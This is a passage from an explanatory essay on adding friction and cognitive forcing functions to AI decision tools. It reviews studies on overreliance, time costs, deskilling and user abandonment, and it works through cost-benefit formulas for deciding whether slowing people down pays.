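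The radiologists who decided first also thought less of the tool. They called it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though that gap could be due to chance. Asked whether the AI had sped them up, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2. The low rating may have been fair even though both groups took about the same time, because those who decided first had already made a full diagnosis when the AI's assessment appeared, so looking at it could only take longer.

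Fogliato and colleagues had no group working without AI, so they could not check this. Some studies of chest scans did make that comparison. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of software that marks possible lung nodules. Compared with working without the software, radiologists took 78 seconds longer when they read a scan on their own before seeing the marks, and 11 seconds less when they saw the marks from the start. They generally found more nodules with the software either way.

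Neither time difference was statistically significant. One estimate comes from three studies and the other from two, and the review includes no research from after 2022. Still, it makes sense that deciding before seeing the AI's answer would take longer than working without AI, unless people put less effort into their first answer because they know the AI's is coming.

### Six frictions on a writing chatbot

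Adding a friction to a generative AI tool can easily make people slower than they would be without AI. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on questions such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They each wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each of six frictions.

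The table shows average results. Workload is the change in NASA-TLX score compared with the ordinary chatbot. Ownership is how strongly people felt the writing was theirs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Recall is how much of their own text they could reproduce later, from 0 to 1.

| Design | How it worked | Minutes | Workload | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | No constraint | 3.15 | – | 2.00 | 0.38 |
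| No AI | Person wrote alone | 4.48 | +3.4 | 4.71 | 0.88 |
| User Echo | Person drafted a tentative answer before the reply | 5.2 to 5.4 | +2.1 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| Hold Reveal | Reply was visible only while the person held down four keys | 5.2 to 5.4 | +4.6 | 3.00 | 0.61 |
| Less is More | Replies were one sentence long | 5.2 to 5.4 | +4.6 | 3.38 | 0.59 |
| Timer Lockout | Reply was visible for 15 seconds at a time | 5.2 to 5.4 | +5.7 | 3.21 | 0.67 |
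| Elenchus | Chatbot replied only with questions | 6.11 | +5.6 | 4.25 | 0.78 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 6.56 | +5.7 | 3.92 | 0.61 |

The ordinary chatbot saved people 1.33 minutes compared with writing alone. Every type of friction added at least 2 minutes to the chatbot time, so people took at least 40 seconds longer than when writing alone. Think Multiplier added the most, 3.41 minutes, which more than doubled the chatbot time.

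All the frictions gave people a stronger sense of ownership than the ordinary chatbot did, and all except User Echo significantly improved recall. But writing the paragraph without AI was better than using any of the frictions on every measure in the table except workload, including ownership and recall. People also reported less workload when writing without AI than with five of the six frictions.

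These results are probably worse than a real product would produce. The topics needed no outside knowledge, so the chatbot had little to contribute, and Chen and Gero did not compare the quality of the paragraphs. People used each interface only once, so they must have spent some of the extra time learning how it worked. Some of the designs were also not really forcing functions, such as the one that made people hold down four keys, which occupied both hands but did not make them think about a topic like nuclear power.

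The logs also contain workarounds. Chen and Gero expected some participants to pad their prompts to reach Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum, so they added a check for repetition. One participant got past it with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in. This is the worst outcome for a designer, because people spend extra time without thinking any more. Other participants relied on the AI less, including one who said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself."

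Frustration rose most with Think Multiplier and Timer Lockout. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". People seem to object most when the effort is out of proportion to the help they get, or when they lose access to an answer that already exists. User Echo, the closest of the six to a decide-first design, caused the smallest rise in frustration.

### Making people wait

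A plain delay is the easiest friction to build, and the time it adds is known in advance. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it started to reply. Participants used it for three tasks each, such as inventing a slogan or advising a coworker, and typically sent five or six prompts in all. Over six prompts, the longest delay added two minutes of waiting and the shortest added 12 seconds.

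The delay did not significantly change people's NASA-TLX scores or how many prompts they sent. Measuring workload alone would therefore have missed the time people lost. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning their next prompt.

People who waited 9 or 20 seconds also rated the replies as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds, although the same model wrote all of them. About three in ten of those who noticed the delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A delay meant as a forcing function could therefore improve people's opinion of an answer they are supposed to question. But trust ratings did not change, and the researchers did not test whether people caught more or fewer errors.

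Tan and colleagues also raise an ethical problem. A user who takes an artificial pause for real deliberation has been misled, even if the designer meant well. They recommend telling users when a delay is intentional, or letting them control it.

### Comparing with no AI

A designer should test three versions on similar cases: no AI, the AI without friction, and the AI with friction. The average times then show how much of the AI's time saving the friction uses up:

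share of saving used up = (time with friction − time with ordinary AI) / (time with no AI − time with ordinary AI)

Dividing the time a friction adds by the time the AI saves gives the share of the saving that the friction uses up. The AI still saves some time if this share is below 1, but people would be faster without it if the share is above 1. In Chen and Gero's experiment, the share was about 1.5 for the friction that added the least time and 2.6 for the one that added the most. For the decide-first design in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment 2, it was 0.3 without timers and nearly 5 with them. That last figure is very imprecise because the AI had saved only about three seconds per puzzle, so a small error in either average would change it a lot. Almost any friction would use up a saving that small.

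The more time AI saves, the smaller the share of that saving a forcing function of a given length uses up. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers took 40 seconds per image without AI and 23 seconds with it. A question that took five seconds to answer would use up about 30% of the 17 seconds saved.

A tool that no longer saves time may still be worth having if it makes people more accurate. With timers in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment 2, people who decided first took 11 seconds longer per puzzle than people without AI, but their accuracy was 0.76 instead of 0.51. More time without AI would probably not have raised accuracy as much, since people with neither AI nor timers took 86 seconds and scored only 0.66. If a tool with added friction is slower than having no AI and no more accurate, people would be better off doing the task themselves.

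## Choosing a form of friction

Users should spend the time a friction adds on the case, not on operating the interface. Chen and Gero's participants who held down four keys to keep a reply on screen were putting effort into the interface, whereas comparing the reply with a source would have been work on the case. This rule is a good start for choosing between designs, but some that follow it still fail. The table shows the main forms.

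| Form | What the person does | What it should make them think about | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced wait | Waits a fixed time for the suggestion | Their own guess at the answer | Waiting, with or without thinking |
| Decide-first | Commits to an answer, sees the suggestion, then keeps or changes the answer | The whole case, before any suggestion can sway them | Doing the task, then comparing two answers |
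| Advice on request | Works on the case and presses a button to see the suggestion | Whether they need help | Working alone for as long as they choose |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Picks a possible answer and reads evidence for and against it | How well each option fits the facts | Reading evidence, often on several options |
| Partial explanation | Reads a suggestion with part of its explanation missing | The missing part | Reconstructing what the interface left out |
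| Question about the plan | Answers a question about the AI's intended steps | Whether the AI has understood the task | Reading the plan and working out an answer |

### Holding the suggestion back

A forced wait, a decide-first design and advice on request all delay the AI's suggestion, but for different reasons. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) traces each to a psychological idea. The wait draws on research suggesting that people decide better when advice comes later. Deciding first should prevent people from anchoring on the suggestion. Advice on request should avoid reactance, or resistance to advice people didn't ask for.

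Only the decide-first design requires people to work on the case before seeing the AI's advice. People can sit out a wait, as many of Su and colleagues' timer group seem to have done, and they can press a button for advice as soon as it appears. A thirty-second wait on 200 decisions a day takes 100 minutes without ensuring that anyone thinks about the case. Advice on request doesn't slow down people who are already sure of their answer. It may suit staff who do the job well without AI, though they will miss some suggestions that would have corrected them.

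Deciding first has the opposite problem, because people spend effort on the whole case, including the parts that the AI would have got right. That is tolerable when the answer is short, such as a diagnosis or a yes or no. For a long document, a designer could ask people to commit to an answer beforehand only on the part that matters most. An analyst might write down the rough profit margin they expect before opening the AI's brief, which takes a minute and would make a wildly wrong figure stand out. This is a guess at a sensible compromise that a team would have to test.

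### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that forcing designs still end with the AI giving a recommendation and reasons for that recommendation alone. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's advice.

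Miller's alternative is hypothesis-driven decision support, and the main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three of seven possible conditions that look likely, without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, for example, the tool lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion is on the back and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (it itches and has an asymmetric shape). The doctor can do the same for the other conditions before deciding.

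All the added effort here should go into the case, and some evidence suggests that good decision makers work this way. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this kind of support. People who got evidence had lower overreliance than people who got recommendations (53% compared with 74%) and took no longer, but their underreliance was higher (24% compared with 18%). If every avoided error became a right answer, the break-even formula used earlier for the meal study implies that evidence would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

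A third group in that experiment saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation. Their overreliance was 54%, almost the same as with hypothesis-driven support, but their underreliance was 41%. So the drop in overreliance may come from removing the recommendation, while the evidence for and against each option helped people keep more of the good advice.

Giving people evidence for and against a decision can also slow them down. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI to report illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the AI was right, those who got this evidence took a median of 236 seconds per decision, versus 204 seconds for those who got a conventional AI explanation, and were right slightly less often (82.0% versus 86.7%). When the AI was wrong, the evidence reduced the loss of accuracy, but it did not reduce excessive removals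 when the AI erred by being too broad.

Miller anticipates much of this, conceding that hypothesis-driven support is unlikely to reduce mental effort and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. An insurer's fraud team with ten difficult claims a week might want it, but a team clearing a thousand routine claims would not.

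### Questions about the AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before they carry out a request, so designers can ask users questions about the plan, which is shorter than the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps.

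Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group answered what-if questions by naming the most critical step and saying what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error, or correctly found none when there was no error.

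Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between the two was significant. Overall cognitive load did not differ significantly between the four groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load".

Neither prompt differed significantly from the control, a "Proceed" button, on overreliance, so the experiment showed only that one prompt did better than the other. Because the control group's rate lay between the other two, part of that gap may come from the what-if questions increasing overreliance.

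A second analysis casts more doubt on the claim. Ghosh and colleagues modeled feedback accuracy, adjusting for the task and for participants' traits, such as need for cognition. The adjusted accuracy rate was 33% in the assumptions group and 52% in the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45). Taken at face value, these results mean that asking about assumptions made people much worse at judging the AI's work. Yet the researchers call them consistent with the raw results, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate.

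The model ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse of their raw order. It also estimates that people judged the flawed drafts more accurately than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. Adjusting for traits and tasks is unlikely to reverse both patterns. Accidentally coding right answers as wrong would reverse them, but the paper does not mention such an error, so this is only a guess.

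If the guess is right, the assumptions prompt did better than the control in the model, and the headline claim is stronger than the raw comparisons suggest; otherwise, the prompt may have done harm. A separate pairwise test in the same appendix finds no significant difference between the two groups, which does not settle whether the guess is right. For now, the experiment gives a designer some reason to ask about assumptions instead of what-ifs, but no firm reason to expect either prompt to work better than none.

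The what-if questions are hard to reconcile with the rule about effort, because answering them is clearly work on the case. But they may have directed that work to the wrong place. Someone looking for the most critical step will tend to pass over irrelevant steps and can't select a missing one. A question about assumptions can direct attention closer to the mistake. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt sent them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material.

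Both kinds of question got the interviewees to look at more of the material. Without a prompt, only four of the 12 had started with the plan. With either prompt, people often went back to source documents they had barely read. In the main experiment, people in the assumptions group also examined more than one step on average, though one was enough to continue, which suggests they weren't just trying to get past the prompt.

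User ratings would have misled a designer here. People rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not reduce overreliance the most, and people found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt. Miller reports a similar preference from a talk, where all but three of more than 100 people said they would rather have Prudence's help than Bluster's. Such answers may predict whether people will tolerate a design, but not whether they will catch more errors with it.

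The prompts also have practical drawbacks. The what-if questions came from a template, but the assumptions prompt needed a language model to write plausible options for every step, and bad options could mislead people. None of the study's four research questions concerned time, so a team using these prompts would have to do its own measurements of the delay.

### When the AI writes the text

A person can accept some parts of an AI-written paragraph and reject others, which isn't possible with a single diagnosis. Ashktorab and colleagues saw this when they asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about human resources policy. Each participant had a reference document and an AI draft for each question. Four of the drafts contained hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the document did not support.

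The researchers gave each participant one of three forcing functions, which appeared on half of the questions:

- **Formulate:** the person wrote an answer before seeing the AI's draft, then chose what to submit.
- **Read First:** the person saw the reference document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight:** colours marked the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's draft.

None of the forms of friction tested significantly reduced the harm from hallucinations. Answers averaged 5.77 on a six-question quality rubric when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was not.

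Some people submitted answers that combined the AI's false statement with the correct answer. One question was about paying for a hotel on a personal trip, and the AI's draft wrongly approved using the company credit card. One submitted answer kept that approval but added the correct, contradictory instruction to use a personal card. Writing an answer first did not protect another participant, in the Formulate group, who initially wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's draft and submitted a reworded version of its false claim.

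These mixtures are also hard to measure. The participant who reworded the false claim never pressed the copy button, and in 45 of the 272 completed tasks people used the AI's text without pressing the button. A team that counts only copied or accepted drafts would miss much of the AI's influence on what people write.

The study is only weak evidence against forcing functions in writing tasks. Only about 11 people used each design. People used the AI's text in 13% of tasks where it contained a hallucination, compared with 92% where it was sound, so the forcing functions had little overreliance to reduce. The drafts came from Flan-T5-XXL, an old model, and a current model's errors may be harder to spot.

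Participants' complaints help explain what can go wrong with each design. One Formulate user pointed out that editing someone else's work is easier than starting from scratch. A Read First user found that design repetitive because the same document appeared again on the next page. A Highlight user said the colours almost never marked the passage containing the answer. Highlighting should have made checking quicker, but it can do that only if it marks the right passage.

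Ashktorab and colleagues also suspect that forcing on some tasks makes people rely on the AI more on others, to make up for the extra work. When their forcing function was switched off, the Formulate group used the AI's text in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for the Highlight group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a company that adds friction to some tasks should check whether people rely on the AI more on the rest.

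### Making checking cheaper

Partial explanations make users work on the case, but much of that effort goes into reconstructing what the system already had. Full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones in de Jong and colleagues' studies, so a designer who has a complete and useful explanation has little reason to withhold part of it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make checking an AI's answers as easy as possible. They ran five maze experiments with 731 people in all. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

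On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because tracing a path saves little work when the maze is easy to solve and a lot when solving it would take a long search.

The researchers also tried giving the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up". People with written directions accepted more of the AI's mistakes than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. Both formats held the same information, but people had to match the written directions to squares before they could judge the path. Although that effort concerns the case, it resembles the effort of operating a clumsy interface.

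In another version, the suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer. But the group had only 15 people, and a real system that could detect an illegal move could avoid suggesting that path.

Raising the reward for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, but highlighting the path had more than twice the effect in the study's statistical models. An employer may find it cheaper to improve the display than to pay people enough to check the AI's answers using a bad one.

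People also valued the easier check, whereas they often dislike forcing functions. In the last experiment, they chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits (ten cents) and solving it with an explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much pay people would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

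The maze experiments did not include a forcing function, so they cannot show which remedy works better. They also used low stakes and flawless explanations. Fok and Weld point out that mazes are unusually easy to check, because finding a route may take an exhaustive search but following one takes a single pass. Even in a maze, a person who sees the AI's path cross a wall learns only that the AI has not justified its answer, and still has to find the right exit. Fok and Weld expect that one highlighted path would help little if the task were to find the exit with the shortest route, because people would need to see the shortest path to every exit.

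Much professional work is harder to check than a maze. One sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born. Judging whether a film review is positive takes more than highlighted phrases, because a negative review may praise the special effects. No explanation can verify a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan, since the outcome partly depends on things nobody knows yet.

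One document can contain both kinds of claim. In the analyst's brief, each revenue figure can link to its line in the company's filing, and a forcing question would add little. A claim that the company's strategy is sound has no such line, so a designer could have the tool ask what the claim assumes or show evidence for and against it. Fok and Weld suggest that the two remedies may work best together, since people who have to stop and think will accomplish more if checking is easy.

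## Calculating whether the slowdown pays

Whatever form a friction takes, it pays when the mistakes it prevents cost more than the mistakes it causes plus the time it adds. Averaged over many cases, that means

*p* × *g* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *l* × *D* + *w* × *t*

On the left, *p* is the share of the AI's suggestions that are wrong, *g* is the extra share of those errors that people catch and fix because of the friction, and *C* is the cost of a missed error. On the right, *l* is the extra share of correct suggestions that people lose, *D* is the cost of losing one, *t* is the added time per case, and *w* is the value of that time.

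Suppose an AI tells a finance team which supplier invoices to pay and which to query. *C* is the cost of paying a false invoice and trying to get the money back, and *D* is the cost of holding up a genuine one until the supplier complains. If *C* and *D* are equal and thinking takes no time, the rule reduces to the accuracy-only threshold from the meal study.

It is easiest to measure everything in minutes of work, so that *w* is 1. Lijo does this with the "break-even defect cost", the cost per missed error at which a faster but less accurate way of working stops being worthwhile. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. Lijo borrowed the idea from health economists, who divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. Researchers can report this figure without deciding what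 an error costs, and readers can compare it with the cost of an error in their own work.

A minute of friction can take more from workers than the minute itself, though, because it also requires some of the effort that Yu and colleagues found AI saves. Each minute is also worth more when there is a backlog.

### The price of an extra correct answer

In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people took 41 seconds per puzzle when they saw the AI's answer first and 55 seconds when they decided first. Their accuracy was 0.74 and 0.76, respectively, counting a second-best medicine as half right. In an hour, a person who saw the AI's answer first would finish about 88 puzzles and get about 65 right, while a person who decided first would finish about 65 and get about 50 right.

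Deciding first therefore adds 14 seconds and 0.02 correct answers per puzzle. A person has to do it on 50 puzzles to get one more right, which takes 50 × 14 = 700 seconds. The slowdown is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake saves more than about 12 minutes of work.

The true extra time per additional correct decision could be far longer, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Going by the published standard errors, deciding first could have raised accuracy by as much as 0.06 or lowered it by about 0.02. Each additional correct decision could therefore take as little as four extra minutes, or deciding first may not improve accuracy at all.

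When people decided first, they accepted the AI's bad recommendations 15 percentage points less often, but their accuracy rose little. Bad recommendations made up 40% of the total, and half of those were second-best medicines that already earned half a point. If people had replaced each bad recommendation they newly rejected with the best medicine, their score would have risen by about 0.045. They gained less than half of that because they either picked another inferior medicine or gave up good advice. If the whole shortfall came from giving up good advice, they gave up about 4% of the AI's best recommendations.

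An organisation could easily overestimate the benefit of this friction by counting mistakes per hour instead of per case. People who decided first made the equivalent of about 16 mistakes an hour, compared with about 23 for people who saw the AI's answer first, but most of that difference comes from doing fewer puzzles.

Completing fewer prescriptions an hour can still be the right choice if mistakes are harmful enough. Suppose there is always another patient waiting, a right prescription earns one point, and a wrong one loses *k* points. The hourly total is 88 × (0.74 − 0.26*k*) without deciding first and 65 × (0.76 − 0.24*k*) with it. Deciding first therefore comes out ahead if *k* is more than about 2.2, meaning a wrong prescription does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good.

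### A more accurate AI and costlier mistakes

The AI in the puzzles was much worse than most organisations would accept for routine work. To see the effect of a better AI, suppose the finance team adds a friction that works about as well as deciding first did. It catches an extra 15% of errors, loses 4% of right suggestions and takes 14 seconds. Each genuine invoice that is delayed takes up five minutes. The table shows the results for 1,000 invoices.

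| AI error rate | Extra errors caught | Right suggestions lost | Minutes added | Friction pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 32 | 233 | 13 minutes |
| 2% | 3 | 39 | 233 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.2% | 0.3 | 40 | 233 | 24 hours |

Each time the AI's error rate falls tenfold, the friction takes roughly ten times as many minutes per error caught. At an error rate of 2%, it takes 429 minutes, counting both the added time and the delayed invoices, and catches three errors. If a false payment takes 40 hours to recover, catching those errors saves 7,200 minutes, so the friction is clearly worthwhile, and it would still be worthwhile at an error rate of 0.2%. But if a mistake takes only 12 minutes to fix, the friction takes more time than it saves in every row.

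In practice *g* and *l* would probably change with the error rate too, so a team should measure them with its own tool.

Checking an AI's work isn't worthwhile if its error rate is low enough. In Lijo's model, the threshold is the average time it takes to find an error divided by the difference between the time lost by missing it and the time it takes to repair it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Below that rate, a friction that got everyone to check the AI's work would waste time.

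### Safety limits and rare disasters

The rule combines saved time and mistakes in one total, so enough saved minutes can make up for any mistake. Organisations that won't accept that trade can instead set a maximum rate of missed errors and choose the quickest design that stays within it.

Suppose the finance team's AI is wrong on 2% of invoices, and staff accept 60% of its errors without friction and 45% with it. They would miss errors on 1.2% of invoices without friction and 0.9% with it. If the team can accept missed errors on at most 1% of invoices, it needs the friction, however slow it is. If the limit is 0.5%, neither design is good enough, and the team needs easier checking or a better model. A limit on missed errors can therefore rule out a design that looks like good value.

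Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also set a minimum for a worker's value to the institution. But they calculate that value by adding up success, failure and effort, so less effort can offset more failures. To prevent this, a safety limit has to apply to errors alone.

Limits are most attractive when the worst errors are rare, because the weighted sum then depends on how often those errors happen, which nobody knows. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 leads to a loss worth 10,000 hours of work. That averages six minutes per invoice, so a friction that catches 15% of such errors saves 54 seconds per invoice. This is more than the roughly 26 seconds lost to the 14-second delay and the correct suggestions that go unused. If such an error happens only once in a million invoices, the friction saves about five seconds per invoice, which is less than the time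 it takes up.

An ordinary trial could not distinguish these two situations. Under the statistical rule Lijo uses, the number of error-free cases needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a given level is about three divided by that level. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 invoices. An average is also a poor guide if a single loss could close the firm, because the firm would not benefit from the time saved on later cases.

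### Who bears the delay and who bears the harm

*C* depends on whose losses are counted. With an error rate of 2%, the finance team's friction is worthwhile if a missed error wastes more than 2.4 hours. If an error wastes one hour of the firm's time and ten of a customer's, the firm will leave the friction out, although it would be worthwhile for the two of them together. A firm that bears the delay but little of the harm has a reason to add too little friction. Better data won't change that, but liability or regulation might.

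The same problem arises within a firm, between staff and employer. Huang and colleagues model a worker who chooses whether to delegate to an AI and how hard to check its output. In their worked example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss. Even without bias or misplaced trust, the worker may sensibly check less than the institution wants. A small difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check and the other to accept everything.

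This complicates both of the usual explanations for overreliance. If an employer adds friction but keeps the same targets, staff have to make up the time with their own effort while the employer gets most of the benefit, so staff have good reason to type a token answer and move on. An employer who has calculated that the friction is worth an extra 14 seconds per case should lower the targets to match. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI for creative ideas, makes the related criticism that earlier researchers asked whether to add friction without asking who has to do the extra work. It suggests sharing that work, for example by having the AI offer several readings of a cryptic idea.

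### People who stop using the tool

Staff can also avoid the slowdown by giving up the tool. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, giving his expert impression rather than a measured result, told Communications of the ACM that doctors and lawyers may put up with friction when the stakes are high, but that people doing routine tasks typically abandon systems that make them think, even if those systems would greatly improve their decisions.

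The people who leave because of the friction may be the ones who most needed it. One participant in *Drag or Traction* copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, and rejected the versions with friction outright.

A small gain in accuracy can be canceled if even a few people stop using the tool. In the timed puzzles, people without AI scored 0.51, so someone who gives up the tool loses 0.23 compared with the ordinary AI, while someone who stays gains 0.02. If more than about 8% of people left, average accuracy would fall below what it was without the friction. This assumes that those who leave go back to working alone, but they might instead paste their cases into a public chatbot that has no friction.

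### Skill as a benefit

The rule counts each case separately, but thinking about one case may make a person better at the next. If so, friction has a benefit beyond accuracy on the current case. That benefit matters most for people who will sometimes have to work without the AI, or whose job is to catch its errors.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from an AI's help. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in one question before any help, one with help and one afterwards. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first and last questions.

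A recommendation with an explanation, the usual design, improved people's choices while they had it but taught them no more than being told "correct" or "not quite" (0.21 compared with 0.19). Having people decide before they saw the recommendation did no better (0.12 compared with 0.16). In a third experiment, the AI gave only the explanation and left people to work out the answer. They learned much more than with simple feedback (0.34 compared with 0.14), and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment.

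So a designer can't assume that the most familiar forcing function preserves skill. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who decide first may think harder about what they already know, then accept or reject the AI's answer without absorbing the explanation. But leaving out the recommendation led people to reject much more good advice in the *From Evidence to Decision* experiment. The AI in the meal questions was always right, and the test came only minutes later. People who enjoy thinking also learned more from the explanations than people who don't (0.39 versus 0.26).

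Newer experiments show more clearly that easy answers can hold back learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. That is worrying for oversight because people who review AI-written code have to find its bugs.

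Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. If a friction could move people from the first habit to the second, it would be well worth the extra 2.5 minutes. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have learned more because they were more curious.

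*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fractions. In its second experiment, 585 people practised with or without a chatbot that had the answers, then worked alone. The chatbot group solved 71% of the final problems, and the other group solved 77%. Within the chatbot group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. These two subgroups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, though they too had chosen how to use the AI.

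The most direct evidence that friction itself protects skill comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles, with some charged 0.1 points per hint and others 0.18. The higher charge adds friction but is not a forcing function. People charged less requested about twice as many hints (6.7 compared with 3.3), though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. After the hints were removed, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been charged less took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those charged more and 92 for those who never had hints. The time people spent working alone predicted their improvement, but the number of hints they requested did not.

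*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback meant to help people regulate their use of an AI assistant made them hand over less of their thinking to it. But all these experiments are short. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, found no study that linked, at any meaningful scale, how individuals used a general-purpose assistant to what they later remembered and could apply without it.

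Evidence from experienced professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. But the study compared two three-month periods, so the patients may have differed.

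Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after they used similar software, over 5,013 examinations. The less experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 31.9% of patients before using the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the before and after rates were about the same. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed. The study found neither lost skill nor lasting improvement, though three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage.

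For now, a team training beginners has good reason to count skill as a benefit of friction if the friction makes them work out part of the answer. For experts, the evidence of this benefit is too limited to justify a slowdown on that basis alone.

### The case for speed

People who put efficiency first can point out that the delay is certain but the benefit usually isn't. Adding 14 seconds to each of a million cases takes nearly 3,900 hours, or about two years of one person's work. When there is a queue, such as patients in a hospital, the delay also makes people wait longer. A team that can just keep up at 41 seconds per case would fall more than 20 cases further behind every hour at 55 seconds.

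Forcing can also do more harm than good when the AI is far more accurate than the person. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. Suppose a forcing function makes that person reject 0.1% of the AI's right answers. In 100,000 cases, they would reject about 100 right answers for the chance to catch one error. Fok and Weld also think it is arguably naive to believe that a person meaningfully oversees such a system if explanations merely lead them to trust it.

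On this view, an organisation should spend its safety budget on better models and on giving people evidence they can check quickly. Both can reduce errors without slowing every decision, and neither drives users away.

### The case for safety

A safety-first designer can reply that someone must first establish the error rate this argument assumes. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 0.85%. A team would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding a single error before it could stop checking with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. A high score on a general benchmark doesn't replace those checks, and a new model or a new type of client can make the old figure obsolete.

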